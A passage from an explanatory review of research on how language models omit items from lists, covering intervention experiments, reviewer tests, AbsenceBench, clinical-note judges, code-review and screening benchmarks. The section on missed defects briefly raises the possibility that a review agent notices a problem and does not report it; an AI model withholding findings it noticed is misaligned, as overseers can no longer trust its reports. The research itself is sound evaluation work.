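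With reasoning, certain attention heads focused on the next record in the passage before the model wrote each list entry. The same kind of classifier now identified the position of each written entry 98% of the time. Switching off these heads raised the failure rate on the next entry by 60 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 80 in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 10 and 7 for random heads.

The researchers could also make a model skip a record. While it was writing an unnumbered list, they replaced the vectors of, for example, the fifth entry with those of the sixth. Qwen3-8B then left out the sixth record and wrote the seventh in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma-4-E4B did the same in 21 of 30. In nearly all of these lists, the model then continued with the next record and did not go back for the one it had missed.

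The models took their totals from the list they had written, not from the original passage, so a record missing from the list was missing from the total too. Once the list was complete, erasing the vectors of the original records left Qwen3-8B's accuracy unchanged at 97%, while erasing the vectors of the written list reduced it to 1%. Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy stayed at 70% when the original records were erased and fell to 15% when the list was erased.

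The researchers caused the omission in these trials, so the results show that a model can skip a record because it lost its place, but not how often this happens on its own. The records also all had the same form, so the models could recognise them without judging their content. In a contract, a model can miss a clause by misjudging it or ending the list too early, even if it never loses its place.

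## Tests of review: why omissions are harder to catch than wrong entries

When Shan and colleagues made a model skip a record, it nearly always continued with the next one and did not go back. A second model, or the same model in a new conversation, can review the finished list, but in the expense example, looking up every entry exposed the wrong ones and not the omission of claim 11. To find that omission, a reviewer has to return to the twelve claims and repeat the original check.

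### When a reviewer can certify completeness

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* proves that omissions are harder to catch than wrong entries. Suppose a reviewer can ask about any candidate and learn without error whether it is correct. The reviewer can then find every wrong entry by checking each item on the list. But to certify that the list is complete, it must also check every candidate left off the list, unless it has other information about the correct items, such as how many there are.

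For example, suppose claims 2, 5, 9 and 11 out of 12 break a rule, but the answer lists only 2, 5 and 9. A reviewer asks about every unlisted claim except claim 11 and finds no breaches. The reviewer would have found the same if claim 11 followed the rule, so they can't tell whether the answer is complete. If they knew at the outset that four claims break the rule, they would know that one is missing, but not which of the nine unlisted claims it is.

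The proof applies equally to people and programs. It matters little when someone can check every candidate, as in the expense case, which takes only nine questions. It matters more for open-ended sets, such as all the defects in a program, where no list of candidates exists. The proof rules out only certainty that nothing is missing, so a random sample of the unlisted candidates can still show that few are likely to be missing.

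A flawless reviewer that only deletes entries raises precision and leaves recall unchanged. Deleting claims 7 and 14 raises the precision of the expense answer from 0.60 to 1.00, but recall stays at 0.75 however many times the reviewer repeats the check. A reviewer that makes mistakes can also delete correct entries, which lowers recall.

### Planted errors in finished lists

To measure how well models review lists, the researchers used 240 sets of synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", WordNet lists archetype, original and pilot. The researchers gave a model the meaning, an example sentence and a proposed list, and asked it to name words to remove and words to add. Each list came in three versions: one correct, one with two wrong words added, and one with two correct words removed.

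| Reviewer | Planted wrong entries caught | Planted omissions caught | Wrong deletions per correct list | Wrong additions per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 1.1 | 5.5 |

The model can catch a wrong entry by checking a word that is already listed, but to catch the omission of "pilot", it has to generate the word itself.

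The 72B model caught more omissions mainly because it proposed more words. It recovered an average of 0.75 of the two missing words per list. If it proposed as many wrong additions on incomplete lists as on correct ones, about 12% of its additions were right, compared with 15% for the 7B model and 20% for the 14B model. These shares are probably too low, because WordNet lacks some real synonyms. For example, "prototype" and "template", which the 14B model gave for the meaning above when it wrote its own list, count as errors.

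Review can reduce recall by removing correct items. The 7B model proposed deleting about two correct words from each correct list, even though the sets contain only three to eight words.

The same paper has some evidence of this from a service that produced 43,227 school test questions. The fill-in-the-blank questions needed a key with every acceptable answer, and the models reviewed their own keys in several rounds. Wrong entries became rarer with each round, while omissions became more common. A commercial evaluator attributed 316 of the failures to omissions from the key and 33 to wrong entries. But when the researchers ran the evaluator again on the same fill-in questions, it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts, so the roughly ten-to-one ratio is unreliable.

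### Correcting for false alarms

A reviewer can catch more omissions by proposing more additions, even if many of them are wrong, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. The researchers therefore took the share of planted errors that a reviewer caught and subtracted the share of correct lists on which it proposed the same kind of edit.

They applied this to GPT-5.1, using the synonyms and the 15-word lists from their listing experiments. With the 15-word lists, the reviewer saw all the words and the rule, which was everything it needed to certify that an answer was complete. The proof therefore cannot explain a failure on these lists.

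| Lists | Planted error | Caught | Same edit on correct lists | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 words and a rule | Wrong entries | 94% | 64% | +0.30 (0.22 to 0.40) |
| 15 words and a rule | Omissions | 64% | 54% | +0.09 (−0.01 to 0.20) |
| Synonyms | Wrong entries | 86% | 65% | +0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) |
| Synonyms | Omissions | 57% | 84% | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.21) |

For omissions from the 15-word lists, the interval includes zero. However, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate understates how well the reviewer finds omissions, because the reviewer must name the exact missing word to catch one, while any addition to a correct list counts as a false alarm. GPT-5.1 named 57% of the missing synonyms, which random guesses would almost never achieve, so its difference of −0.27 does not mean that it did worse than chance.

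GPT-5.1's false alarms still make its warnings weak evidence that a list is incomplete. It proposed additions to 84% of the correct synonym lists. Even if it proposed additions to every incomplete list, an addition would be only about 1.2 times as likely on an incomplete list as on a correct one. For the 15-word lists, it would be at most 1.8 times as likely.

The paper's standard protocol turns reasoning off. A little reasoning removed most of GPT-5.1's listing errors, so it would probably improve review too. However, the researchers tested reasoning only on listing and on writing software tests.

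### Merging ten lists and filtering them

The researchers also had a model write ten lists with random sampling, merged them, then asked the same model a yes-or-no question about every word. They expected merging to recover omissions and the questions to remove wrong entries.

| Model | Recall, one list | Recall, ten lists merged | Recall after filtering | F1, one list | F1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
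| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The test almost certainly used synonyms, although the caption of the paper's results table names the 15-word lists. The text describes an open-ended task and compares the results with the synonym scores. The numbers also fit synonyms better. A single list scored 0.17 to 0.23 in this test, and the same models scored 0.15 to 0.25 on synonyms elsewhere in the paper but 0.26 to 0.48 on the 15-word lists. Merging ten attempts in this test gave the three larger models a recall of 0.49 to 0.55, while merging only eight on the 15-word lists gave them 0.65 to 0.80.

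The ten merged lists missed about half of the synonyms. A filter can't restore missing words, so with a recall of 0.55, even a perfect filter could reach an F1 of only 0.71. The actual filter also discarded correct words, including more than half of those the 3B model had found. The researchers think a model judges its own proposals poorly because many are borderline cases.

F1 may understate how well the procedure works, because it counts real synonyms that WordNet lacks as errors. Recall does not have this problem, and the 7B model's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.49, which could be a worthwhile gain for someone who minds omissions more than wrong entries. The experiment has little bearing on expense claims or log lines, because their candidates are already known and a model can judge each one without first having to generate it.

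### Comparing two texts

A reviewer may also have a complete original to compare with the answer. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of this task. They removed about 10% of the lines from a document, showed models the original and the shortened version, and asked for the missing lines. In one prompt, they presented the shortened text as a student's recitation of a poem and asked which lines the student had left out.

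The benchmark's 4,302 cases use three kinds of document: poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, number sequences that rise or fall in regular steps or appear in random order, and sets of proposed code changes from GitHub, each with 10 to 200 added or deleted lines. The average prompt is only 5,000 tokens long. The score for each kind is an F1 that pools the lines from all its documents.

| Model | Average | Code changes | Number sequences | Poems |
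|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2 | 30.9 | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 91.4 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 4.9 |

Reasoning raised the average score by 7.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.7 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but used about 8,000 extra tokens per case. The models often wrote several times as much reasoning as there was text in the original document, so Fu and colleagues suggest that the models were reconstructing the document to find the gaps.

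Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that scattered gaps are harder to fill than long ones, because the model has to start and stop more often. Scores may also fall because false reports make up a larger share of the answer when there are fewer missing lines to find. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly reports 2% of the lines that are still there. In a poem of 1,000 lines with 100 missing, its F1 is 0.81. With ten missing, it reports 8 correct lines and about 20 wrong ones, and its F1 falls to 0.42. A reviewer of a nearly complete answer also has few omissions to find, so its false reports can likewise outnumber its correct ones.

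Fu and colleagues propose that attention causes the problem, because a removed line leaves no keys in the shortened version for a query to match. To test this, they put the marker "<missing line>" in every gap. The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick.

The result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the markers also show how many gaps there are and where, which would help whatever made the gaps hard to find. The missing line does have keys in the original, which is in the same prompt. A model could in principle look for a match for each original line, but that requires a separate search every time. Even with every gap marked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 64.9 on code changes, so finding the gaps was not its only difficulty. Markers also don't solve the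 problem in practice, because whoever inserts them must already know where the omissions are.

In another test, Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them, and three models had to find the added lines. The models scored nearly 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. These scores overstate how much easier insertions are to find than omissions, because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter* and must have stood out in a poem or code.

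A newer model does much better on the simpler texts. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) re-created AbsenceBench and tested a model it labels Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences. On code changes, the model scored 44.7 with evaluation code written directly from the AbsenceBench paper, but 23.4 when the researchers first converted the paper into their own metadata format. Because the same model's scores differed this much, small differences between AbsenceBench scores from separate studies are not worth interpreting. AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, ranks only the 14 models from the original study, so it gives no evidence about the leading models of 2026.

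For a comparison of this kind, an ordinary program is the better tool. Two lines of Python find the missing lines:

```
kept = set(edited_lines)
missing = [line for line in original_lines if line not in kept]
```

The program stores the lines of the shortened text and then checks whether each original line is among them. It would miss a deleted refrain if another copy remained in the poem, but a standard file-comparison tool handles that case too.

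### Suggesting items that are already there

A model that looks for omissions can also propose an item that the list already contains. *Attention Overflow* (Sileo, 2024) gave models a shuffled list with one element removed and asked for the missing element. For the list 5, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8, 4, the answer is 2. Other lists contained films a user had watched. Many suggestions could be reasonable, but a film already on the list is always a mistake.

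The six models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to answer immediately, without an explanation. Most were fairly accurate on lists of fewer than 128 numbers. Beyond 256 items, all of them lost accuracy and increasingly named items already in the list. Sileo suggests that a model has to form a candidate and compare it with every listed item at once, and that it has too few layers to do this for a long list. He did not examine the models' internals to test this.

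Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on lists of fewer than 256 numbers improved its performance on similar lists, but not on longer lists or lists of other kinds of items.

The same model was better at detecting whether a given number was in the list. Its accuracy was about 75% on lists of fewer than 1,024 numbers, compared with 50% for guessing. A program can do this check perfectly and reject any suggestion that repeats a listed item, but each rejection means another attempt. If 90% of suggestions are repeats and each attempt is independent, it takes ten attempts on average to get a new item, and that item may still not belong in the list.

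### Omissions from clinical notes

A program can compare lines or numbers, but it can't compare a conversation with a summary that uses different words. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in notes that AI systems write from medical consultations. A second model, the judge, reads the transcript and the note and reports errors. The researchers made 293 pairs of notes that were identical except that one note was missing a fact, and 202 pairs in which one note had an added or altered statement.

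The researchers tried eight designs for the judge, which differed in whether it had to check completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT-family model with reasoning off. They measured how often the judge rated the faulty note below the intact version, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.50. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

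In practice, the judge sees one note and has no intact version to compare it with. The first rows of this table show two of the eight designs, and the next rows show two methods that list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
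| Eight scores for accuracy and completeness, combined | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in one prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first design flags many notes with omissions, but it also flags nearly a third of the complete ones. In a related test on medical texts, Fox and colleagues added an instruction to check for completeness. Physicians had labelled the errors in the texts, and none were omissions. With the instruction, the judge flagged 97% of the faulty texts instead of 88%, but also 73% of the correct ones instead of 53%. The higher detection rate therefore did not reflect a better ability to tell faulty texts from correct ones.

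Listing the facts helps because it turns the open question "is anything missing?" into questions about particular facts. The researchers estimate that the list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement, and that giving a separate verdict on each fact accounts for the rest. In the short-list experiments, models also did better when they had to give a verdict on every word. Reasoning matters too. With reasoning off, the prompt in the last row of the table had scored only 0.55 on omissions when the researchers compared each note with its twin.

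Even the best method misses 63% of the notes with omissions. Some of these omissions are debatable, because 57 of the 293 notes still state the removed fact elsewhere. But even when the fact was completely gone, the best of the eight original designs rated the faulty note lower in only 69% of pairs.

A judge from the Gemini family showed the same pattern, scoring 0.95 to 0.96 on added or altered statements and 0.55 to 0.68 on omissions. Human reviewers may not share this pattern. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, doing about as well on omissions as on false statements. Reviewing messages is a different task, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people can miss many errors without being especially likely to miss omissions.

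## Field evaluations of code review: how many known defects are found

Before programmers merge a change into a shared program, a colleague usually reads it and comments on anything that looks wrong. Many teams now also give this job to AI agents, models that can open files and run commands. In the tests with planted errors, the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it themselves. But nobody knows how many defects a real change contains, so anyone building a code review benchmark must first establish what a reviewer should have found.

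### Where the right answers come from

Some benchmarks take their list of known defects from human reviewers' comments. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MCR-Bench, which contains 2,269 review tasks built from comments that led programmers to revise their code. A model turned the comments into descriptions of defects, and experienced developers checked the descriptions. The list omits any defect that no reviewer mentioned, and 22% of its entries are purely cosmetic complaints. The researchers also removed changes that later turned out to have introduced a bug, which excludes the clearest cases of defects that reviewers missed.

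Other benchmarks start from a bug fix and trace it back to an earlier change. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-Bench, a collection of bug reports from open-source Python projects, each paired with the code that fixed the bug. The version history shows which change last wrote each line that the fix altered. If all the lines trace to one change, that change becomes the test case, and the bug is the defect a reviewer should have caught. A model also screened out bugs it classified as unpreventable by careful review. This left 584 of 2,294 bugs, and 174 of the 500 in a human-validated subset.

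Tracing a defect through the code's history can blame the wrong change, because someone who only reformatted a line appears as the last to write it. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend more tests that run the code. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran such tests for most of their 265 security flaws. They tried the same attack on three versions of the program, and normally accepted a case only if the attack failed before the change, worked after it, and failed again after the repair.

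The confirmed defects in a benchmark are only the ones that somebody found. Suppose a change contains five defects, users have reported one of them, and an agent finds two of the others. The agent's true recall is 0.4, but its measured recall is 0. Over many changes, measured recall is a good estimate of true recall only if the known defects are about as easy to find as the unknown ones.

In *PROBE* (2026), the best of ten models found less than 21% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. Recall depended mostly on how many findings a model reported (correlation 0.94). At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a fixed bug, but this is not a reliable measure of precision because some of the others may be real bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

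### Useful comments and missed defects

Pereira and colleagues tested nine review systems on the 174 validated changes. They ran each of four models in two ways, with a single pass over the change and with self-review, in which the model looks again for bugs it missed. The ninth was Google's commercial product Gemini Code Assist. Three other models judged whether each comment identified the known defect, made another valid point, or was noise.

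| System | Known defects detected | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, self-review | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2, self-review | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, self-review | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

The two figures for Gemini Code Assist are compatible because one is a share of changes and the other is a share of comments. Suppose a product writes 200 comments on 100 changes, each with one known defect. Eight comments identify different known defects, 148 make other valid points, and 44 are noise. The product has detected 8% of the known defects, and 78% of its comments are useful. Writing nothing about a change lowers its detection rate but not the share of its comments that are useful, just as an omission lowers recall but not precision.

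The usefulness figure is also much less certain. Judges rated between 58% and 98% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, while its detection rate varied only from 7.5% to 8.6% depending on the judge. The judges were instructed to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. With another version of the instructions, one judge's usefulness score for GPT-5.2's single-pass comments fell from 99% to 35%.

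Each test has only one known defect, so a system gets full credit for finding it even if it misses others in the same change. Pereira and colleagues state this limit. With a detection rate of one third, the share of reviews that found every defect may therefore be lower than a third. If a change had three defects and a reviewer had an independent one-in-three chance of finding each, it would find all three only about 4% of the time.

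### Severity, kind of defect and later rounds

The first version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026), tested only GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Self-review raised recall from 27% to 33% for GPT-5.2 and from 18% to 28% for GPT-5-mini, but lowered the share of useful comments from 84% to 66% and from 74% to 48%, respectively. In the November version, self-review raised both measures for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a judge for both versions, and the scores it gave show the same reversal, so the choice of judge model does not explain it. At least with some prompts, models can evidently detect more defects without producing more noise.

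Recall was higher for severe defects in both versions. In the November results with self-review, GPT-5.2 detected 46% of the high-severity defects and 27% of the medium ones, and GPT-5-mini detected 49% and 26%. The pattern is similar on MCR-Bench, where seven models detected an average of 52% of major defects and about 40% of minor and trivial ones.

The results by kind of defect are much weaker evidence, because some kinds have very few examples. In the first CR-Bench, no system found any memory defects, and recall was highest for defects that affect speed or reliability. But in the November labelling of the 174 changes, only one defect concerns memory and two affect speed, while 144 are errors in the structure or logic of the code.

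Real reviews often take several rounds, because the programmer revises the code and the reviewer looks again. In MCR-Bench, the model has to report the defects in each round and label each one as new, still open, fixed or reintroduced. The F1 scores of all seven models fell by 2 to 12 percentage points from the second round to the sixth. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model overall, fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Later scores are erratic. GPT-5.2 was back at 0.60 in the ninth round, and four models scored exactly one third in the tenth, which suggests that very few tests go that far.

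Four programmers sorted the models' errors by likely cause. They attributed 25% of the missed defects to forgetting, where a model stopped mentioning a defect that was still there. The prompt included the earlier discussion, so the model could have carried the defect over. In another 15%, the model mistook a partial fix for a complete one. About a third of the false reports were defects that the programmer had already fixed.

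### Newer models that can search the repository

The CR-Bench models date from 2025 or early 2026, and the eight systems built on them were given only the change, not the rest of the program. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that could search the whole repository. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, human reviewers caught the defect before the merge, and in the other half it was found afterwards. The table averages the two halves.

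| Model | Findings per review | Known defect is the first finding | Known defect is among the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 72% |

Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the defects that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is more comparable with results from CR-Bench-v2, whose defects all came from later fixes. GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of such defects in this study and 33.7% in CR-Bench-v2 with self-review. The projects and procedures differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that better models account for much of the rise from one third to nearly two thirds.

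The same researchers calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the defects. The calculation includes only defects that people eventually found, so the real share is probably lower.

Results were also up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from two large private repositories. Only 23% of the defects there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. To find the others, a reviewer needed to know about the rest of the program or run it. Defects in larger changes were also less likely to be found.

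The range is similar for security flaws. In the tests by Yang, Yang and colleagues, eight models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the 265 flaws. Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol found the most. Even combined, the eight models missed 23 flaws.

### When the reviewer must give a verdict

When models review hardware designs, they seem more prone to reject correct designs than to miss faulty ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) collected 114 digital circuit designs written in code, each in a correct and a faulty version. A model received the specification and one version, usually a few dozen lines long, and had to call it correct or buggy. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty versions, but the share of correct versions rejected ranged from 2% to 59% across all 12.

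The task is easier in one respect, because the model has everything it needs in a short prompt and must reach a verdict on it. An agent reviewing a large change has to choose where to look, and its comment counts only if it identifies the particular defect. Mahmud's main scores count a faulty circuit as caught even if the model rejects it for the wrong reason. This was fairly rare, since 94% of the correct rejections named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, rejecting 74% of the faulty circuits but correctly explaining the fault in only 41%.

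The threshold for raising a problem also differs. Suppose a reviewer thinks a piece of code is defective with probability p, a missed defect costs M, and a false alarm costs F. Raising the problem is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should report a possible defect whenever its probability is above 10%. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Models may not make this calculation, but instructions can make them more or less likely to report a defect. Mahmud's prompt included a warning not to assume that valid code does what it should, which favours rejecting code. The standard prompt in CRBugBench encouraged agents to report only important findings, which favours reporting fewer defects.

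Requiring a verdict does not guarantee few misses, however. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) also required models to accept or reject what they reviewed, and most models accepted the great majority of wrong items.

| Test | Model | Faulty items accepted | Correct items rejected | Gap in rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLReviewBench | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 95 points |
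| RTLReviewBench | GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 39 points |
| BOBA | Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 15 points |
| BOBA | GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 1 point |

The last column subtracts false alarms from catches, as in the tests with planted errors, so a reviewer that guesses scores zero. GPT-6 Astra accepted fewer faulty items than Claude Opus 5.5 in the BOBA test, but it rejected faulty and correct items almost equally often.

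The share of bugs found also depends on which kind of bug is tested. Mahmud compared real bugs from AI-written code with artificial ones, made by changing a single operator or value in a correct circuit, across 42 designs. The 12 models missed real bugs in 28 of 504 cases and artificial ones in 9 of 504. A team that tests its reviewer with simple planted bugs may therefore overestimate how many real ones the reviewer will catch.

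### Unread, misjudged or unreported

An agent may miss a defect because it never read the code, read it and thought it was fine, or noticed the problem and did not report it. Better coverage helps with the first cause, a better model or more context helps with the second, and different instructions help with the third.

Logs provide good evidence of unread code. Yang, He and colleagues recorded which files each agent opened and checked whether the file with the defect was among them. If an agent never opened that file and did not see the relevant lines in the change or in a search result, it cannot have judged them. Opening the file does not prove that the agent judged those lines, because a model can have a file in its prompt and still pass over a line. CR-Bench can't distinguish these cases, since its systems received the whole change at once and left no record of what they considered.

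Misjudgment seems to be common with security flaws. In 68% of the misses that Yang, Yang and colleagues examined, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw, often in the same function, but described a different mechanism. These agents had opened the right file, but some may have misunderstood the faulty lines, while others may have stopped at another suspicious line nearby without checking the faulty ones.

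Problems that an agent notices but doesn't report are the hardest to identify, because the review looks the same as if the agent had never noticed them. Three comparisons give indirect evidence. When Yang, He and colleagues replaced the standard prompt with one that encouraged thoroughness, detection improved by up to 5.8% and the reviews cost about 10% more. Recall on the security flaws was 8.3 percentage points lower with OpenAI's Codex Security tool than with the same model in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, mostly because of cases where Codex Security reported nothing. Claude Opus 5 found far more defects than Opus 4.8 when the first five findings were counted, but only slightly more when just the first was counted, and it reported over twice as many findings overall. A change in which problems the agents reported could explain all three results, but the agents may also have searched more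 or less thoroughly.

Mahmud's standard format required models to give the verdict before the reason, and in 15 answers the explanation contradicted the verdict. Gemma 4, for example, called a circuit correct and then explained why it was buggy. All 15 contradictions disappeared when the reason had to come first. Putting the reason first and telling the model to trace the circuit step by step raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly by reducing false rejections.

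When an agent misses a defect, asking it about that specific piece of code would help to separate the causes, as the paired requests did for short word lists, but the question would also draw its attention to the right place. Even if the agent then recognised the defect, we couldn't tell without seeing its reasoning whether it had originally overlooked the defect or decided not to report it.

### What people do after an AI review

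A review with no comments lowers the chance of a defect by less than one might expect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes contain one defect each, and an agent detects 64% of the defects and raises no false alarms. It comments on 128 changes, and 72 of the other 872 are defective. The chance of a defect in a change without comments is therefore about 8%, down from 20% before the review. If the agent detected a third of the defects, the chance would be about 14%.

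There is no direct evidence on whether people check less carefully after such a review. In the closest experiment, which Yang, He and colleagues cite, expert developers received AI-written reviews that did contain comments. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

People seem to become less critical of code that AI agents write. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of such code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. The agents' changes had not become smaller either, though size is a crude measure of how hard a change is to review.

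Some changes get no human review. In the open-source AI projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. The review rate was below 30% for accounts that use automation to submit large numbers of changes.

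## Field evaluations of document screening, audits and monitoring

Document screening requires a decision on every document, whereas an agent that reviews code has to choose where to look. Researchers screen documents for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on one question. They search databases for anything that might be relevant, read the title and abstract of each record, and then read the full text of the studies they kept. If they wrongly exclude a study based on its title and abstract, they normally never see it again.

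Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) report in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* that a person needs about 89 seconds to screen a record, or about 25 hours for a thousand. A model is much faster. If it gets one record per prompt and returns a verdict each time, it can't skip any, so any relevant record it leaves out was misjudged.

### How many relevant studies models and people find

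Several teams have compared models with people on the same records. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) gave 800 abstracts from 23 medical reviews to three researchers and six models in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*. Cao (2026) tested otto-SR, a system built on language models, on 32,357 records from five reviews. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) used 1,131 records from their own review of what people's gaze means to others in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. One person screened all the records, four assistants split the screening between them, and the researchers ran models over the full set seven times.

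| Test | Model or system | Its recall | People's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanghera and colleagues | GPT-4o | 91.1% | 72.0% to 77.5% |
| Sanghera and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60.5% | 72.0% to 77.5% |
| Cao | otto-SR | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Figalová and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 82% to 83% | 82% to 83% |
| Figalová and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 | 83.9% | 82% to 83% |

The people in these tests missed between 17% and 28% of the relevant studies, so a model can match them while missing a similar share. The first test may underestimate people, though, because its three researchers judged abstracts from 23 unrelated medical topics, whereas people conducting a real review know their subject.

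The gaze review shows how much the inclusion rule matters. A study that tracks eye movements may not ask what a glance means to people, and the word "gaze" may not appear in one that does. Neither people nor models found more than 84% of the eligible studies.

A high recall can also come from a lenient prompt. Sanghera and colleagues wrote five versions of their prompt, each more lenient about keeping records than the last. With the second most lenient version, GPT-3.5 found every relevant study but also kept 61% of the irrelevant ones. In the gaze review, Gemini 3.1 kept 57% of all records, while GPT-5.4 and the people kept 42% to 45%. Gemini found only three to five more eligible studies than the others did, and left some 130 to 160 more full texts to read.

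Precision depends heavily on how rare the relevant studies are. Of Sanghera and colleagues' 800 abstracts, 271 were relevant, about a third. The complete search results for the same reviews contained 119,695 records, of which about one in 440 was relevant. In the small set, GPT-4o correctly kept 247 abstracts and wrongly kept about 55, or 10.4% of the irrelevant ones, so its precision was 82%. At the same rate, it would wrongly keep about 12,400 records from the complete results, and its precision would be 2%. The researchers measured precision between 0.4% and 9.6% on the complete results, depending on the model. Screening at this precision can still save a review team work, since the team would read fewer than 13,000 records instead of nearly 120,000.

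### Which studies should count

Recall depends on which studies the model should have found. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* compared GPT-4o with two lists of studies in one medical review. GPT-4o kept all the studies that ended up in the review. Of the studies that people had kept after reading the abstract, it kept 58% to 100%, depending on the round of searching. People keep many doubtful studies at the abstract stage and reject them after reading the full text. If they keep 100 studies at first and only 20 end up in the review, a model that keeps those 20 and 38 of the others has a recall of 58% against the abstract-stage list and 100% against the final list. Recall against the final list is more useful, because excluding a study that people would have rejected later does no harm.

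Even the final list may be incomplete. Figalová and colleagues could confirm that a study was eligible only if they had its full text. They did not fetch the full texts of 209 of the 1,131 records and could not obtain another 63. Any eligible studies among those 272 are missing from the 316 they used to calculate recall, so the true recall of both people and models could be lower than the table shows.

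Cao's team also ran otto-SR on 146,276 records from 12 published Cochrane reviews, which are medical reviews known for thorough methods. According to *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the system found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had 64, and wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. Two people checked every discrepancy. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original searches, because otto-SR updated the reviews as well as repeating them. But if the original reviewers missed even a few, a test that treats their list as complete counts a model's correct finds as mistakes. With otto-SR's data, two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and one lost it.

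### Twenty studies in one prompt

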